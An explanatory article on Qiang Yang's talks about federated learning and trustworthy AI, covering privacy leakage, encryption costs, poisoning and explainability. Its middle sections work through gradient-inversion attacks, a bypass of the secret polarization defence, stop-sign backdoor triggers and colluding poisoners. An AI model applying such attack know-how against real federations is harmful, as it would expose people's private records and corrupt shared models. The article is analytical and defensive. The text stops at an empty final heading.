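# Qiang Yang's talks on trustworthy AI and AI governance in Chinese forums

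## What has Qiang Yang told Chinese audiences about trustworthy AI?

Qiang Yang (杨强) is a computer scientist who studies how to train AI models when data is scarce, or when it is split among owners who won't share it or aren't allowed to. He is best known for his work on federated learning, in which several data holders train one model together by exchanging information about the model while each keeps its raw data. In talks since 2019, he has presented this technique as a large part of what would make AI trustworthy, meaning that people could safely rely on it with their data and their money.

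For much of that time Yang was both chief AI officer of WeBank, a Chinese online bank, and chair professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), according to HKIAS, an institute for advanced study at City University of Hong Kong. He was also president of Open Islands, an open-source community for privacy computing, the Chinese umbrella term for methods that compute on data without revealing it. A biography from IEEE, the engineers' association, adds a non-executive directorship at the telecoms operator China Mobile and an honorary vice presidency of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. He has since moved to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU). PolyU's *Professor Yang Qiang Featured in Global Views Monthly Interview* (2026) lists him as the university's chief AI officer and director of both its Academy for Artificial Intelligence and its Research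 Institute for Federated Learning. The research institute opened on 1 April 2026, and PolyU's *Establishment of Research Institute for Federated Learning (RIFL)* (2026) gives its aims as better data governance, privacy protection and "secure and trustworthy AI". Yang is therefore not a neutral assessor of federated learning, since he has spent years building it and now runs an institute devoted to it.

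There is little record of what Yang said in his talks. Much of it consists of slides, which show his headings and diagrams but not his spoken words, and three of the better-documented talks (2019, 2020 and 2025) were for international conferences or workshops. For Chinese audiences, there is a deck from a 2021 symposium, a notice for a lecture in Guangzhou and a university's report of a keynote in Hong Kong in April 2026. Another deck, from December 2022, does not name a venue. Yang may also have spoken at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, CCF-GAIR, the BAAI Conference, the World Internet Conference or the Zhongguancun Forum, all Chinese events where AI researchers speak, but none of these documents records it. The Professor Yang in PolyU's *Championing AI equity* (2026), who gave a keynote at WAIC 2026, is Yang Hongxia, the executive director of the academy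 that Qiang Yang directs.

### Data silos and the two forms of federated learning

A machine-learning model improves with more examples, but an organisation often needs examples that somebody else holds. DigFin's *What is Federated AI?*, a trade-press explainer based on Yang's account, uses the example of a bank or insurer that wants to build a credit model. A very large firm may have enough data, but a mid-sized one does not, and privacy, security and data-localisation rules make it hard for either to get more. The result is a data silo, a body of data that law, commercial interest or technology keeps separate from other data.

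Federated learning trains a model on data from separate silos without combining them. In *An Introduction to Federated Learning*, the deck for the 2021 symposium, Yang compares the model to a sheep and the data to grass. Companies have usually bought grass from many farms and brought it to the sheep. Federated learning leads the sheep from farm to farm, so it feeds at each one and the grass stays where it grew. The deck also summarizes the idea as "Move models instead of data" and describes the data as "usable but not visible", his English for the Chinese slogan 可用不可见. The analogy leaves out whether the information that leaves a participant can reveal the data behind it, a serious technical question that Yang raises on a later slide.

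The form of federated learning used depends on how the data is split. In horizontal federated learning, participants hold the same features about different people. For example, two banks in different cities might each hold the income and repayment history of their own customers. Training together lets the model learn from more people, but doesn't add features about each person. In each round, every participant calculates locally how the shared model should change, masks the result and sends it to a server. The server combines the masked results without access to any participant's unmasked result, then returns the combined result so that all participants can update their copies of the model.

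In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different features about the same people. Yang has used the example of a retailer and a bank since at least 2019. He gives the columns generic labels, with X1 to X5 for the features and Y for the outcome the model should learn to predict, which could be whether a customer defaults.

| Person | Retailer: X1, X2, X3 | Bank: X4, X5 | Bank: Y |
|---|---|---|---|
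| U1 | 9, 80, 600 | 6000, 600 | No |
| U2 | 4, 50, 550 | 5500, 500 | Yes |
| U3 | 2, 35, 520 | 7200, 500 | Yes |
| U4 | 10, 100, 600 | 6000, 600 | No |
| U5, U6, U7 | on file | no record | no record |
| U8, U9, U10 | no record | on file | on file |

The retailer cannot build the model alone because it has no labels (Y). The bank alone could train on seven people with two features each. Together they can train on the four people they share, with five features each. Yang acknowledges that the vertical form "increases data dimensionality at the cost of sample size". Before training, the two companies run a matching procedure that shows each of them only which customers they have in common. They also have to keep cooperating after training, because each holds half of the model and the bank would lose the retailer's half if the partnership ended. When the bank wants a prediction about a new customer,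 it sends the retailer an encrypted identifier, the retailer returns a partial score from its half of the model, and the bank adds its own.

### From data shortage to three laws, 2019 and 2020

Yang prepared the earliest of the talks, *GDPR Data Shortage and AI*, for an international audience at the 2019 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In it he described two problems. One is that most applications have only small amounts of data. A law firm that wants software to review contracts typically has 10,000 to 20,000 labelled examples, and a lender may have about 100 large loans to learn from. Yang recommended transfer learning, which adapts a model trained where data is plentiful to a task where data is scarce. He compared this to a driver who goes from mainland China, where traffic keeps right, to Hong Kong, where it keeps left, and has to find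 what stays the same.

The other problem is that data is fragmented, and for this he recommended federated learning. Over 80 per cent of enterprises' information sits in silos, according to one slide, which gives no source for the figure. Alongside it he listed the legal pressures of the time: the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), California's consumer privacy act, China's Cybersecurity Law and the fines against Facebook and Google. A small change of wording in the later decks shows that he saw this pressure growing. In 2019 the slide on data sharing was headed "Difficult, Impossible or Immoral". By the 2021 symposium the heading had become "Difficult, Impossible, Illegal", though the bullet points were nearly the same.

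Law is only half of why companies keep their data to themselves. The other half is that they gain nothing by contributing it, and Yang gave this problem a formula. In simplified notation, a federation owes data owner *i* the amount

u_i = ω·q_i + c_i + b_i + w_i

where q_i measures how much the owner's data improved the shared model, c_i is the cost of contributing it, b_i is the backlog of payments still due, w_i reflects how long the owner has waited, and ω sets the weight on quality. If the federation has a budget B to pay out in some period, owner *i* receives the share B·u_i / Σu. An owner with mediocre data and a long unpaid bill can thus collect more, for a while, than one with excellent data. Once the backlog is gone and no new costs arise, only quality counts. The question of how to keep data owners in a federation returns in the decks of 2021 and 2022. For Yang, then, cooperation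 between silos was from the start a matter of paying people as well as of protecting them.

In China, Yang was making larger claims for federated learning. In a May 2020 report on a textbook he had written with colleagues at WeBank, the news site Huanqiu (2020) quoted him as calling it the foundation for the large-scale collaboration of next-generation AI and saying that it met the needs of both technology and society. This is one of the few statements by him that survive in Chinese, and Huanqiu did not report where he made it.

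Two months later the argument widened from data to AI as such. Yang (2020), in *Three New Laws of AI*, a deck for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A robot may not harm a human, must obey humans unless that would cause harm, and must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two duties. Yang's replacements read:

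- "AI should protect user privacy."
- "AI should protect model security."
- "AI requires understanding of humans."

The slide that opens the relevant part of the deck words the last law as "AI should explain itself to humans", which rules out the other possible reading, that AI must understand people. The wording of the security law changes too, and by more. Its opening slide reads "AI should be safe", which here means safe from sabotage and theft, since the material that follows is all about attackers who corrupt training data, fool a finished model or extract private information from it.

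Yang's three laws resemble Asimov's less than the title suggests. Asimov's laws apply to a robot that makes choices, and they are ranked so that the robot knows which to follow when two conflict. Yang's are requirements for the people who build and run a system, and he did not rank them, although they can also conflict. For example, a bank that explains in detail why it refused a loan may reveal something about the other customers whose records were used to train the model. All three laws reflect a view of AI's role that Yang presented just before them, on a slide about the era of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He said that much of the field was pursuing automation, such as unmanned vehicles, but that AI "needs humans as companions" who debug and supervise it, and to whom it must explain its results.

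Yang gave privacy more slides than the other two laws combined. Of the 56 slides, 28 come under privacy, 14 under security and 8 under explanation, and the last four security slides return to privacy. Most of the privacy part introduces federated learning, and the applications include a health code for the Covid-19 pandemic. The three laws gave a framework of principles to a technique Yang already had, and he had much more to say about the law it serves. No Chinese version of the talk has been found, so the laws count as something he told an international workshop.

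### The symposium of 2021 and "trustworthy" federated learning

The symposium deck is the fullest record of what Yang presented at a Chinese event. The materials list (*资料*) of FATE, the open-source federated learning platform begun at WeBank, associates it with the 2021 symposium on federated learning (2021联邦学习专题研讨会). The slides are mostly in English, with Chinese on some diagrams. One shows holders of siloed data choosing a federation to join, training a model in it, and dividing the revenue it earns. Another gives a loan example with local details. A partner company has a business's invoice totals for the past three and six months, WeBank has the business's central-bank credit score and its likelihood of falling behind on payments, and a taxpayer number links the two sets of records.

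Yang also reported that, in work against money laundering, federated models raised recall (the share of real cases that the system catches) by 15 per cent and audit efficiency by more than 50 per cent. The slide has no baseline, sample size or definition of audit efficiency, so the figures show little more than what WeBank was telling potential partners.

The following year, Yang put the word "trustworthy" in the title. *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Yang, 2022) opened with a bank that wants to know whether an applicant has already borrowed elsewhere, a media company that knows how people behave but not how they repay, and hospitals that want to detect strokes early. The numbers are more specific than before, though they are uneven. For one credit model that drew on several data sources, he gave an AUC of 0.70, which means that the model ranks a random bad borrower as riskier than a random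 good one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is useful to a lender but modest, and without the bank's AUC before it found partners, nobody can tell how much the federation contributed. On stroke prediction, one slide gives accuracy above 80 per cent, with gains of 10 to 20 per cent for smaller hospitals. A later slide calls the same 80 per cent an "improvement", which is presumably a mistake.

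Near the end, the deck lists five things that "trustworthy" adds: privacy protection, model protection, the model's intellectual property, explainability and open source. The 2020 laws are all still there. Ownership and openness are new, and ownership gets the most attention, with slides on outsiders who steal a trained model, free riders who join a federation just to take the resulting model, and hidden watermarks that owners could use to prove a model is theirs. Explainability, a law of AI two years earlier, has a single slide, which advertises a new book. Several other slides cover participants who conspire to send in corrupted updates. This agenda suggests that Yang had seen federations run between real companies, where the partners worry about each other at least as much as about the public. By the end of 2022, his idea of trustworthiness, which in 2020 had mainly concerned what users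 were owed, also covered what members of a federation owed one another.

### Large models and agents, to 2026

Yang next connected these ideas to large language models, the systems trained on enormous amounts of text that power today's chatbots. HKUST's Guangzhou campus listed him to speak on the subject in a distinguished lecture open to the public. The listing, *Trustworthy Federated Learning and Federated Large Language Models*, is undated, but it describes him as WeBank's chief AI officer and an HKUST professor, which puts the lecture before his move to PolyU. In the abstract, he placed federated learning at the intersection of AI and privacy computing and promised to review its progress and remaining challenges. The Chinese version adds that industry and researchers should now focus on, among other things, connecting federated learning seamlessly with large models.

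A more detailed record of his argument comes from Vancouver, where he gave a keynote at a workshop alongside ICML on 14 July 2025. According to PolyU's *Prof. Yang Qiang gave an in-depth presentation on federated learning* (2025), he proposed "federated foundation models", which combine a large pre-trained language model with smaller models for particular domains, and "agentic federated learning", which uses language models to build intelligent agents on devices at the edge of a network. He also pointed to collaborations in finance and scientific research.

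The idea of a federated foundation model is close to ideas he raised in 2019. He noted then that small data and fragmented data often occur together, pointed to BERT, an early pre-trained language model, as the direction transfer learning was taking, and asked how to do transfer learning "without sharing data". A general model that hospitals or banks adapt to their own fields without pooling their records is one answer to that question, at a much larger scale. PolyU's summary includes no experiments or figures showing how well the approach works.

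At the same time, the International Congress of Basic Science, which opened in Beijing on 13 July 2025, gave an award in his absence to his best-known paper on federated learning. According to PolyU's *Prof. YANG Qiang co-authored the paper "Federated Machine Learning"* (2025), his co-author Yang Liu accepted the award and gave the speech, so the remarks made there should not be counted as Qiang Yang's.

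His latest recorded statement, an interview with the Taiwanese magazine Global Views Monthly that PolyU reported in June 2026, dealt mainly with the obstacles to putting AI into practice and how to educate people for it. His keynote of 29 April 2026 in Hong Kong, "On Future of AI and Federated AI", bears more directly on trust. He gave it at a PolyU forum on OpenClaw, software for building AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions of their own. PolyU (2026) reports that Yang named data shortage, privacy leakage and collaboration among many agents as challenges for AI, and presented federated learning and "federated agents" as key solutions. Data shortage had been in the title of his 2019 talk and privacy had been the first of his laws, but the agents were new, and he had extended his federated approach to cover them.

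At the same forum, Yang Liu, now co-director of the research institute, explained that a federated agent keeps its data and model local and works with other parties' agents "without privacy leaks". PolyU does not describe how the agents would prevent leaks. The promise is bold because agents cooperate by sending each other messages, and a message can reveal a customer's secrets at least as easily as a model update can.

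## How does federated learning protect private data, and where does it fail?

Federated learning keeps raw records where they are, but the participants still have to exchange information. How private the records stay depends on what that information reveals and who can read it. In the slides on the first of the three laws, Yang divides a training round into six steps. The second step is encryption. Each participant encrypts its locally trained model before uploading it, and the server combines the models in encrypted form. Yang ends the slide by asking how a server can build an update from models it cannot read.

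### A training round between two banks

Suppose two banks train a credit model together. The first has 100 records and the second has 300. After local training, the model's weight on income is 0.6 at the first bank and 0.9 at the second. Every record should count equally, so the shared weight is (100 × 0.6 + 300 × 0.9) / 400 = 0.825.

If the banks sent 60 and 270, the server would have both banks' weights. In secure aggregation, the banks first agree on a random number that they keep secret from the server, say 17. The first bank sends 60 + 17 = 77 and the second sends 270 − 17 = 253. When the server adds them, the 17s cancel and it gets only the total, 330. Real systems pick the random numbers from such a wide range that the number a bank sends reveals nothing about its weight.

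With homomorphic encryption, the server does not learn even the total. Paillier, the scheme built into FATE, turns a number h into gʰ·rⁿ mod n², where g and n are public and r is random. Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds their exponents, so g⁶⁰ × g²⁷⁰ gives g³³⁰, and a bank with the private key can decrypt the product to get 330. *BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a set-up in which one participant creates the keys and shares them with the other participants but not with the server. If any participant passes the private key to the server, the server can decrypt what every participant sends.

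Neither method hides one bank's number from the other. The first bank knows the total and its own 60, so it can subtract to get the other bank's 270. If it also knows that the other bank has 300 records, it can divide to get that bank's weight, 0.9. Encryption can't prevent this, because the total is what the banks wanted to compute. With ten banks, the same subtraction gives only the sum of the other nine, which reveals much less unless eight of those nine share their numbers with the first bank.

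### How a gradient gives away a record

Sharing model updates can put private data at risk because an update contains a gradient, the list of numbers specifying how to change each parameter to reduce error on the training data. Sending new weights instead of gradients doesn't help much, because the server knows the old weights. After one step of local training, the difference between the old and new weights is the gradient times a known step size.

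A linear model with two features predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. If it is trained to minimise the squared error e², where e is the prediction minus the true outcome, the gradient for the bias b is 2e, and the gradients for the two weights are 2e·x₁ and 2e·x₂. Each weight gradient is therefore the bias gradient multiplied by a feature of the record. If a bank trains on one customer and sends weight gradients of (12, 20) and a bias gradient of 4, the server can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to get (3, 5), which is the customer's record. It can also recover the true outcome by calculating the model's prediction for (3, 5) and subtracting e, which is 2.

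*Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* (Fan, Ng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same relation holds in any fully connected layer of a neural network. Training on several records at once obscures the relation because their gradients are added together. If a second customer, (1, 2), has a bias gradient of −2 and weight gradients of (−2, −4), the totals become 2 and (10, 16). Dividing the weight totals by the bias total gives (5, 8), which matches neither customer.

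*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced an attack for networks where division fails. The attacker starts with random input, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the input until this gradient matches the one the participant sent. The attack recovered images pixel by pixel and text token by token (a token is a word or part of one), although many people had thought gradients were safe to share. But the paper's public code ran the attack on LeNet, a small and old image network. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the attack still works on modern networks.

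The guessing attack, which tries to reconstruct training images from participants' updates, mostly fails. Valadi and colleagues tested it with an "honest-but-curious" server, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the updates. They gave the attacker the correct labels and a stronger version of the attack, but still concluded that reconstructing images "appears improbable" in modern configurations, even when a participant trains on one image at a time. The attack failed on all three object detectors they tested in normal training, and only one became vulnerable when its normalisation layers ran in the mode meant for finished models. Most of the team works at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, but a university group reached a similar result. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that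 larger batches, higher image resolution and several steps of local training all weaken the attack. They also proved that an upper bound on the attacker's error grows with the square root of batch size and resolution. Their experiments are better evidence than this proof, because an upper bound cannot show that the error must be large.

Baochun Li, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, goes further. In the abstract of his lecture *Does Federated Learning Preserve Data Privacy?*, he writes that the published claims about gradient leakage "are not valid in our experiments", for both images and language. Li ran the experiments on Plato, a framework he wrote, but the abstract does not give the models, batch sizes or attacks. The 2025 studies largely support him on ordinary image training with an honest server. But for two reasons, they don't support a general claim that federated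 learning keeps data private.

First, an attacker may have more control or knowledge. A malicious server can alter the model it sends to participants so that their updates reveal more. Guo and colleagues found this very effective, though participants can detect it if they inspect the model. An attacker who already knows what the data tends to look like can also recover more of it, a case Valadi and colleagues exclude from their conclusion. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that recover large batches, accumulate leakage over many rounds, or extract text from language models.

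Second, most of this evidence is about images, but the banks in Yang's examples hold tables. A loan record has a few columns rather than thousands of pixels, and many credit models are close to the linear one above. Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to such data. They also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model weights they exchanged might expose patient information, and the providers did not extend the project.

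Vertical federated learning can leak data in a different way. The bank has the outcomes, and during training it sends gradients to the retailer so that the retailer can improve its half of the model. *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2022), which Yang co-wrote, describes how the retailer can use these gradients to infer the outcomes. In some designs the sign of each gradient is enough. The retailer could then learn which of its customers had defaulted without access to the bank's records.

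### What encryption and noise cost

Yang compares three defences. Homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation protect data strongly without reducing the model's performance, but they are slow. Differential privacy is fast but may compromise both privacy and performance. The table also lists the attacker that each defence assumes.

| Method | Main cost | Effect on accuracy | Protects against |
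|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Heavy computation and much larger messages | None from the encryption itself | A server that lacks the private key |
| Secure multiparty computation | Many messages, and algorithms that engineers must redesign | Little or none | The other parties, as long as too few of them collude |
| Differential privacy | Very little computation | Falls as the noise grows | Anyone who sees the noisy result |

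In secure multiparty computation, the parties work on pieces of numbers, and no single piece reveals the original number. A bank might split 60 into 913 and −853 and send each piece to a different server. Each server adds up the pieces it receives from all the banks, and adding the servers' totals together gives the sum of the banks' numbers. The banks' trick with the 17 is a simpler method of the same kind.

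Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that no single record has much influence on it. If two datasets differ by one record, the probability of any given result may differ by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that is about 10.5 per cent. Noise can limit some leaks that encryption can't. If the second bank adds noise before it contributes, the first bank's subtraction no longer gives exactly 270. But when Fan and colleagues made the noise much smaller than the gradients, the guessing attack recovered training images almost completely. When they made it larger, accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They attacked batches of one to eight images, which are so small that averaging adds little protection to the noise.

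The computing and network load of encryption was a serious obstacle in 2020. Zhang and colleagues tested FATE with nine participants in five data centres on three continents. Turning on Paillier encryption made each training step 96 to 154 times slower and increased network traffic more than 150-fold. Participants then spent under 0.5 per cent of their time calculating gradients, which is the actual learning. The team's contacts at WeBank said that most of the bank's federated applications could not handle the load of encrypted gradients, and so were limited to cases such as departments of one company or partners who trusted each other. Yang presented encryption as step two of the training round that same month, but most of WeBank's applications apparently ran without it.

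BatchCrypt, which Yang presented in the same deck, reduces the computation and network traffic that encryption adds. It rounds each gradient to a 16-bit integer, joins about a hundred of them into one long integer and encrypts that once. Spare bits between the values stop one sum from spilling into the next. Compared with FATE's own slow encryption, training steps ran 23 to 93 times faster and network traffic fell by a factor of 66 to 101. The rounding reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. In the paper's projections for full training runs, BatchCrypt is still slower than training without encryption.

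| Model | No encryption | FATE's own encryption | BatchCrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 3.2 hours | 122.5 hours | 8.9 hours |
| AlexNet, a larger image network | 34.2 hours | 9,495.6 hours | 131.3 hours |
| LSTM, a text model | 12.3 hours | 8,484.4 hours | 105.2 hours |

BatchCrypt cuts the time to train AlexNet with encryption from 13 months to five and a half days, compared with a day and a half without encryption. It doesn't work for vertical federated learning, which involves multiplying encrypted tables of numbers, so it would not have helped Yang's retailer and bank. A later scheme for FATE, *FLASHE* (2021), takes at most 6 per cent longer than unencrypted training and adds no network traffic. It does this by giving up the separate public and private keys that Paillier uses. The slowdown from encryption in 2020 is therefore no longer a good reason to leave horizontal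 federated learning unencrypted.

### Does privacy have to cost accuracy?

In the 2020 slides, Yang also credited WeBank researchers with a theoretical proof that a federation can "completely defend against Deep Leakage Attacks" without losing model performance. In the abstract of a workshop keynote that year, *Balancing Efficiency and Security in Federated Learning*, he said the method "guarantees training data privacy". Two years later he co-wrote a theorem under which privacy trades off against performance.

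In 2020, Fan and colleagues proposed the secret polarization network. Each participant adds a branch to the shared model and keeps the branch's parameters private. The branch has its own training objective, which changes the gradients the participant shares by an amount unknown to an attacker. Fan and colleagues argue that an attack must fail once this amount is large enough compared with the original gradients. In their tests on small images, accuracy was on average 5 to 20 per cent higher than with the noise-based defences, at levels of protection they considered satisfactory. They did not compare the method with encryption.

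Yang's summary of this work is too strong. The paper's theory covers when reconstruction fails, but its evidence that performance is maintained is experimental. The theory also has a gap, as the linear example shows. Suppose the secret branch adds 6 to the bias gradient of 4. Because it trains on the same record, (3, 5), it also adds (18, 30) to the weight gradients. The server divides the new weight gradients, (30, 50), by the new bias gradient, 10, and recovers (3, 5) again. Yet the addition is 1.5 times the original gradient, which under the paper's condition should guarantee that the attack fails. This method of bypassing the defence requires a single record and a fully connected first layer. Fan and colleagues tested the guessing attack on image networks, so their experiments would not have revealed it.

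The theorem comes from Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*. It states that

C₁ ≤ ε_p + C₂·ε_u

Here ε_p is the privacy leakage, which measures how much an attacker's beliefs about the private data change after seeing the protected updates. It is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the attacker's beliefs before and after, averaged over the participants. The utility loss, ε_u, is how much worse the final model performs because of the protection. C₁ is the value of ε_p with no protection, and C₂ is a constant that depends on the data, the protection method and the way performance is measured. With invented values of C₁ = 0.5 and C₂ = 2, reducing the leakage to 0.1 would mean a utility loss of at least 0.2. If the utility loss were zero, the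 leakage would be at least C₁, so the protection would not have reduced it.

But the theorem assumes that the protection changes the final model, and that most of the changed versions are noticeably worse than the best one. That makes sense for noise, but it fails for the two banks, whose masks cancel and leave 0.825 unchanged. Zhang and colleagues accordingly find no utility loss for secret sharing. They find that homomorphic encryption gives a server without the key no information, but also leaves it with a useless model. The participants, however, have the key and can use the model perfectly well.

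The follow-up paper by Zhang, Kang and colleagues counts utility for participants who have the key, and there Paillier's utility loss is zero. It also adds a third quantity, the loss of efficiency ε_e:

ε_p + (C_d/2)·ε_u + (C_x/2)·ε_e ≥ C₁

C_d and C_x are again constants that depend on the situation. This inequality does not strictly cover Paillier encryption, which fails the condition about changed models, but a companion result covers it and shows that reducing leakage must reduce efficiency. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that cryptographic methods sacrifice only efficiency for privacy.

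The different assumptions reconcile Yang's two positions for encryption, since the model can stay just as accurate and the participants need more time and network traffic instead. They only partly reconcile the positions for the secret network. A defence could stop an attacker from rebuilding a picture and still reveal something about it, such as whether it shows a face, so blocking one attack is compatible with a theorem that covers every kind of leakage. But nobody has shown that the secret network falls outside the theorem's condition, and Yang's use of "completely" and "guarantees" would require proof of that or some other proof.

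### Fine-tuning large language models together

The federated foundation models that Yang proposed in 2025 raise the same issues at a larger scale. PolyU's summary of the talk does not describe what the participants would exchange. A common approach is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which each participant freezes a copy of the same pre-trained model and trains a small add-on with its own documents. The participants send the add-on's parameters or gradients to the server, which averages them and returns the result.

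In the popular version called LoRA, the add-on to a large table of weights is the product of two thin tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 16.8 million entries, while two thin tables of width 8 have 65,536 in total, or 256 times fewer, so encrypting them takes much less computation. But using two tables also complicates the averaging. If one participant's two factors are 1 and 1 and another's are 3 and 3, their products are 1 and 9, which average to 5, but averaging the factors first gives 2 × 2 = 4. The server must either accept this error or combine the add-ons in a more complicated way.

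Private data can still leak when participants send fewer numbers. Guo and colleagues attacked image models that participants fine-tuned in this way, and recovered low-resolution images but not high-resolution ones. With language models, an attacker can also use the list of numbers that the model keeps for each word in its vocabulary. If participants train and share those lists, the words with non-zero gradients are often exactly the words in the documents. Freezing the lists prevents this, but a server can still try to guess text that matches the gradients of the add-on.

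Encryption would stop the server from doing this, but it would not protect the participants from each other, for the same reason as with the two banks. They all need the decrypted add-on to use the model. If the add-on has memorised a passage from one hospital's records, another hospital may be able to extract it with the right prompt. Of the three defences, only differential privacy limits what the finished model can reveal, and it makes the model less accurate.

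## What do security, explanation and audit add, and which risks remain?

Privacy methods limit what partners and outsiders can learn from training. They don't stop a participant from sabotaging the model or help a borrower find out why the bank refused a loan. Yang's laws on security and explanation address those two problems. He said much less about audit, which would let a third party check afterwards how a federation trained its model and who took part.

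### Backdoors and fooled cameras

In the 2020 deck, Yang sorted attacks by when they happen. A poisoning attack corrupts training. In his example, someone adds a yellow pixel to pictures of stop signs in the training data and labels them as speed limits. The finished model reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reads any stop sign with the pixel as a speed limit. Researchers call the hidden rule a backdoor and the pixel its trigger. Ordinary tests don't find the backdoor because none of the test pictures has the pixel.

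The slides also describe a way to look for backdoors. For each kind of sign, engineers search for the smallest change that makes the model classify every picture as that sign. For a speed limit sign, that change should be large. If changing one pixel is enough, that pixel is probably a trigger, and the engineers can remove the neurons that respond to it.

In an adversarial attack, someone with no access to a model's training makes small changes to an input that cause a normally trained model to get it wrong. Yang's example is a face-authentication system. Suppose a simple one multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and accepts a face if the total is above zero. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that raises the total. The total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, enough to turn a score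 of −1 into 1, although no single pixel looks different. Yang's slide recommends training the model to give the same answer for every input close to a training example, but this gives no assurance against larger changes.

Federated learning makes poisoning easier because nobody else sees a participant's data. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes participants who corrupt their data, for instance by relabelling apples as bananas, from those who alter the update itself. To alter an update, a participant only has to change the numbers it sends. If the first of the two banks in the earlier example sends −270 instead of 60, it cancels out the second bank's 270, and the shared model gives income no weight.

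### Finding participants who conspire

A server can protect itself from one rogue participant by discarding updates far from the rest, or by taking the median instead of the average. Both defences weaken when several attackers coordinate, because a cluster of similar false updates pulls the median towards it and no longer looks like outliers. In his 2022 deck, Yang presented a method for this problem called FedSpectral. The method is called FedCut in the Chinese notes on the results slide and in *FedCut* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2022), which Yang co-wrote.

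The server scores how similar each pair of updates is, using exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets the scale. With σ = 1, updates of 1.0 and 1.1 score 0.995, while 1.0 and −2.0 score 0.011. The server then treats the participants as a network, with these scores as link strengths, and cuts it where the links are weakest. It combines the scores from all rounds so far, which makes attackers who keep acting together easier to spot.

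The server decides how many groups to look for by calculating the network's eigenvalues, a ranked list of numbers that reflects how the network clusters, and finding the largest drop in the list. Suppose 30 of 100 participants are hostile. If they all send the same false update, the largest drop comes after the second number, so there are two groups. There are 31 groups if they send unrelated noise, because the honest participants form one group and each hostile participant is alone in its own. The server keeps the largest group and discards the others.

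Attackers can also copy one honest participant, so that its data counts 31 times. Each copy looks normal by itself, but the copies resemble each other far more than honest updates do. They and the honest participant form a tight cluster, separate from the other 69 participants, and the server removes the whole cluster.

Gu and colleagues simulated 100 participants on one machine and compared FedCut with eight other defences under nine kinds of attack. The table shows the shared model's accuracy with 30 attackers, using the most damaging attack for each defence.

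| Images | Plain averaging, no attack | FedCut | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92.5% | 91.9% | 74.3% |
| Clothing | 90.1% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.4% | 63.1% | 12.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 per cent on each dataset, and for every other defence at least one attack reduced the model's score on CIFAR-10 to near that level. Yang's slide gives a mean above 92 per cent and a worst case above 87 per cent. The first figure matches the paper's mean for digits and the second matches its worst case for clothing, so they probably come from different datasets.

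FedCut's results are strong against the tested attacks, all of which aimed to lower overall accuracy. The stop-sign backdoor leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, so the experiments don't show that FedCut would catch it. The method also assumes that the largest group is honest, which makes little sense in a federation of two or three banks. It compares participants' updates to a shared model, so it can't help Yang's retailer and bank, which train different halves of a model.

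### Explaining a refused loan

Yang's main example for the third law is a bank's decision on a loan of 100,000. His slide shows a developer, a regulator and a borrower, with a note that explanations should suit people at different levels. It lists the reasons "Good Liquidity", "Low Liabilities" and "Low Risks", which explain an approval. A refusal is harder to explain, because the borrower may want to contest it.

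| Person | What they want to know | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | What counted against me, and what could I change? | Your debts are 60 per cent of your income and you paid late twice. With debts of 40 per cent, you would have qualified. |
| Developer | Did the model rely on something it shouldn't? | How far each input moved this score, and which kinds of applicant the model gets wrong |
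| Regulator | Does the bank treat applicants fairly and lawfully? | Refusal and error rates for different groups, the sources of the data, and who approved the model |

Yang's slides list three approaches to explaining a model's decisions: use a model simple enough to read, trace a neural network's output back through its layers, or build a simple model that imitates a complicated one. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) takes the last approach. To explain one decision, it creates many slightly altered versions of the case and records the model's answer to each. It then fits a simple model to those answers, giving more weight to versions close to the original. In Yang's example, a model mistakes a husky for a wolf, and LIME traces the error to the snow in the background.

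LIME's explanation is useful to a developer, who can see that the model learned to recognize snow instead of wolves. But it covers only cases close to the one being explained. Suppose a model calculates risk as the debt ratio times the number of late payments. For someone with no late payments, a higher debt ratio doesn't change the risk, so LIME would show that debt doesn't matter. For someone with four late payments, raising the debt ratio by 0.1 adds 0.4 to the risk. Both explanations are right, but neither gives the regulator the model's general rule. LIME also explains only the model's behavior, so it can't establish that debt causes people to default. It wouldn't reveal a backdoor either, unless someone happened to use it on a picture with the trigger.

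Vertical federated learning also makes decisions harder to explain, a problem Yang's slides don't raise. The retailer sends the bank only a partial score, so the bank may know that the retailer's data counted against a borrower without knowing which purchases did. The bank also can't run LIME on that data without the retailer's help, because LIME uses altered records of customers who don't exist, and the retailer would have to create and score them. A full explanation therefore requires the retailer to disclose some of the information the federation was meant to keep private.

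### What a watermark proves

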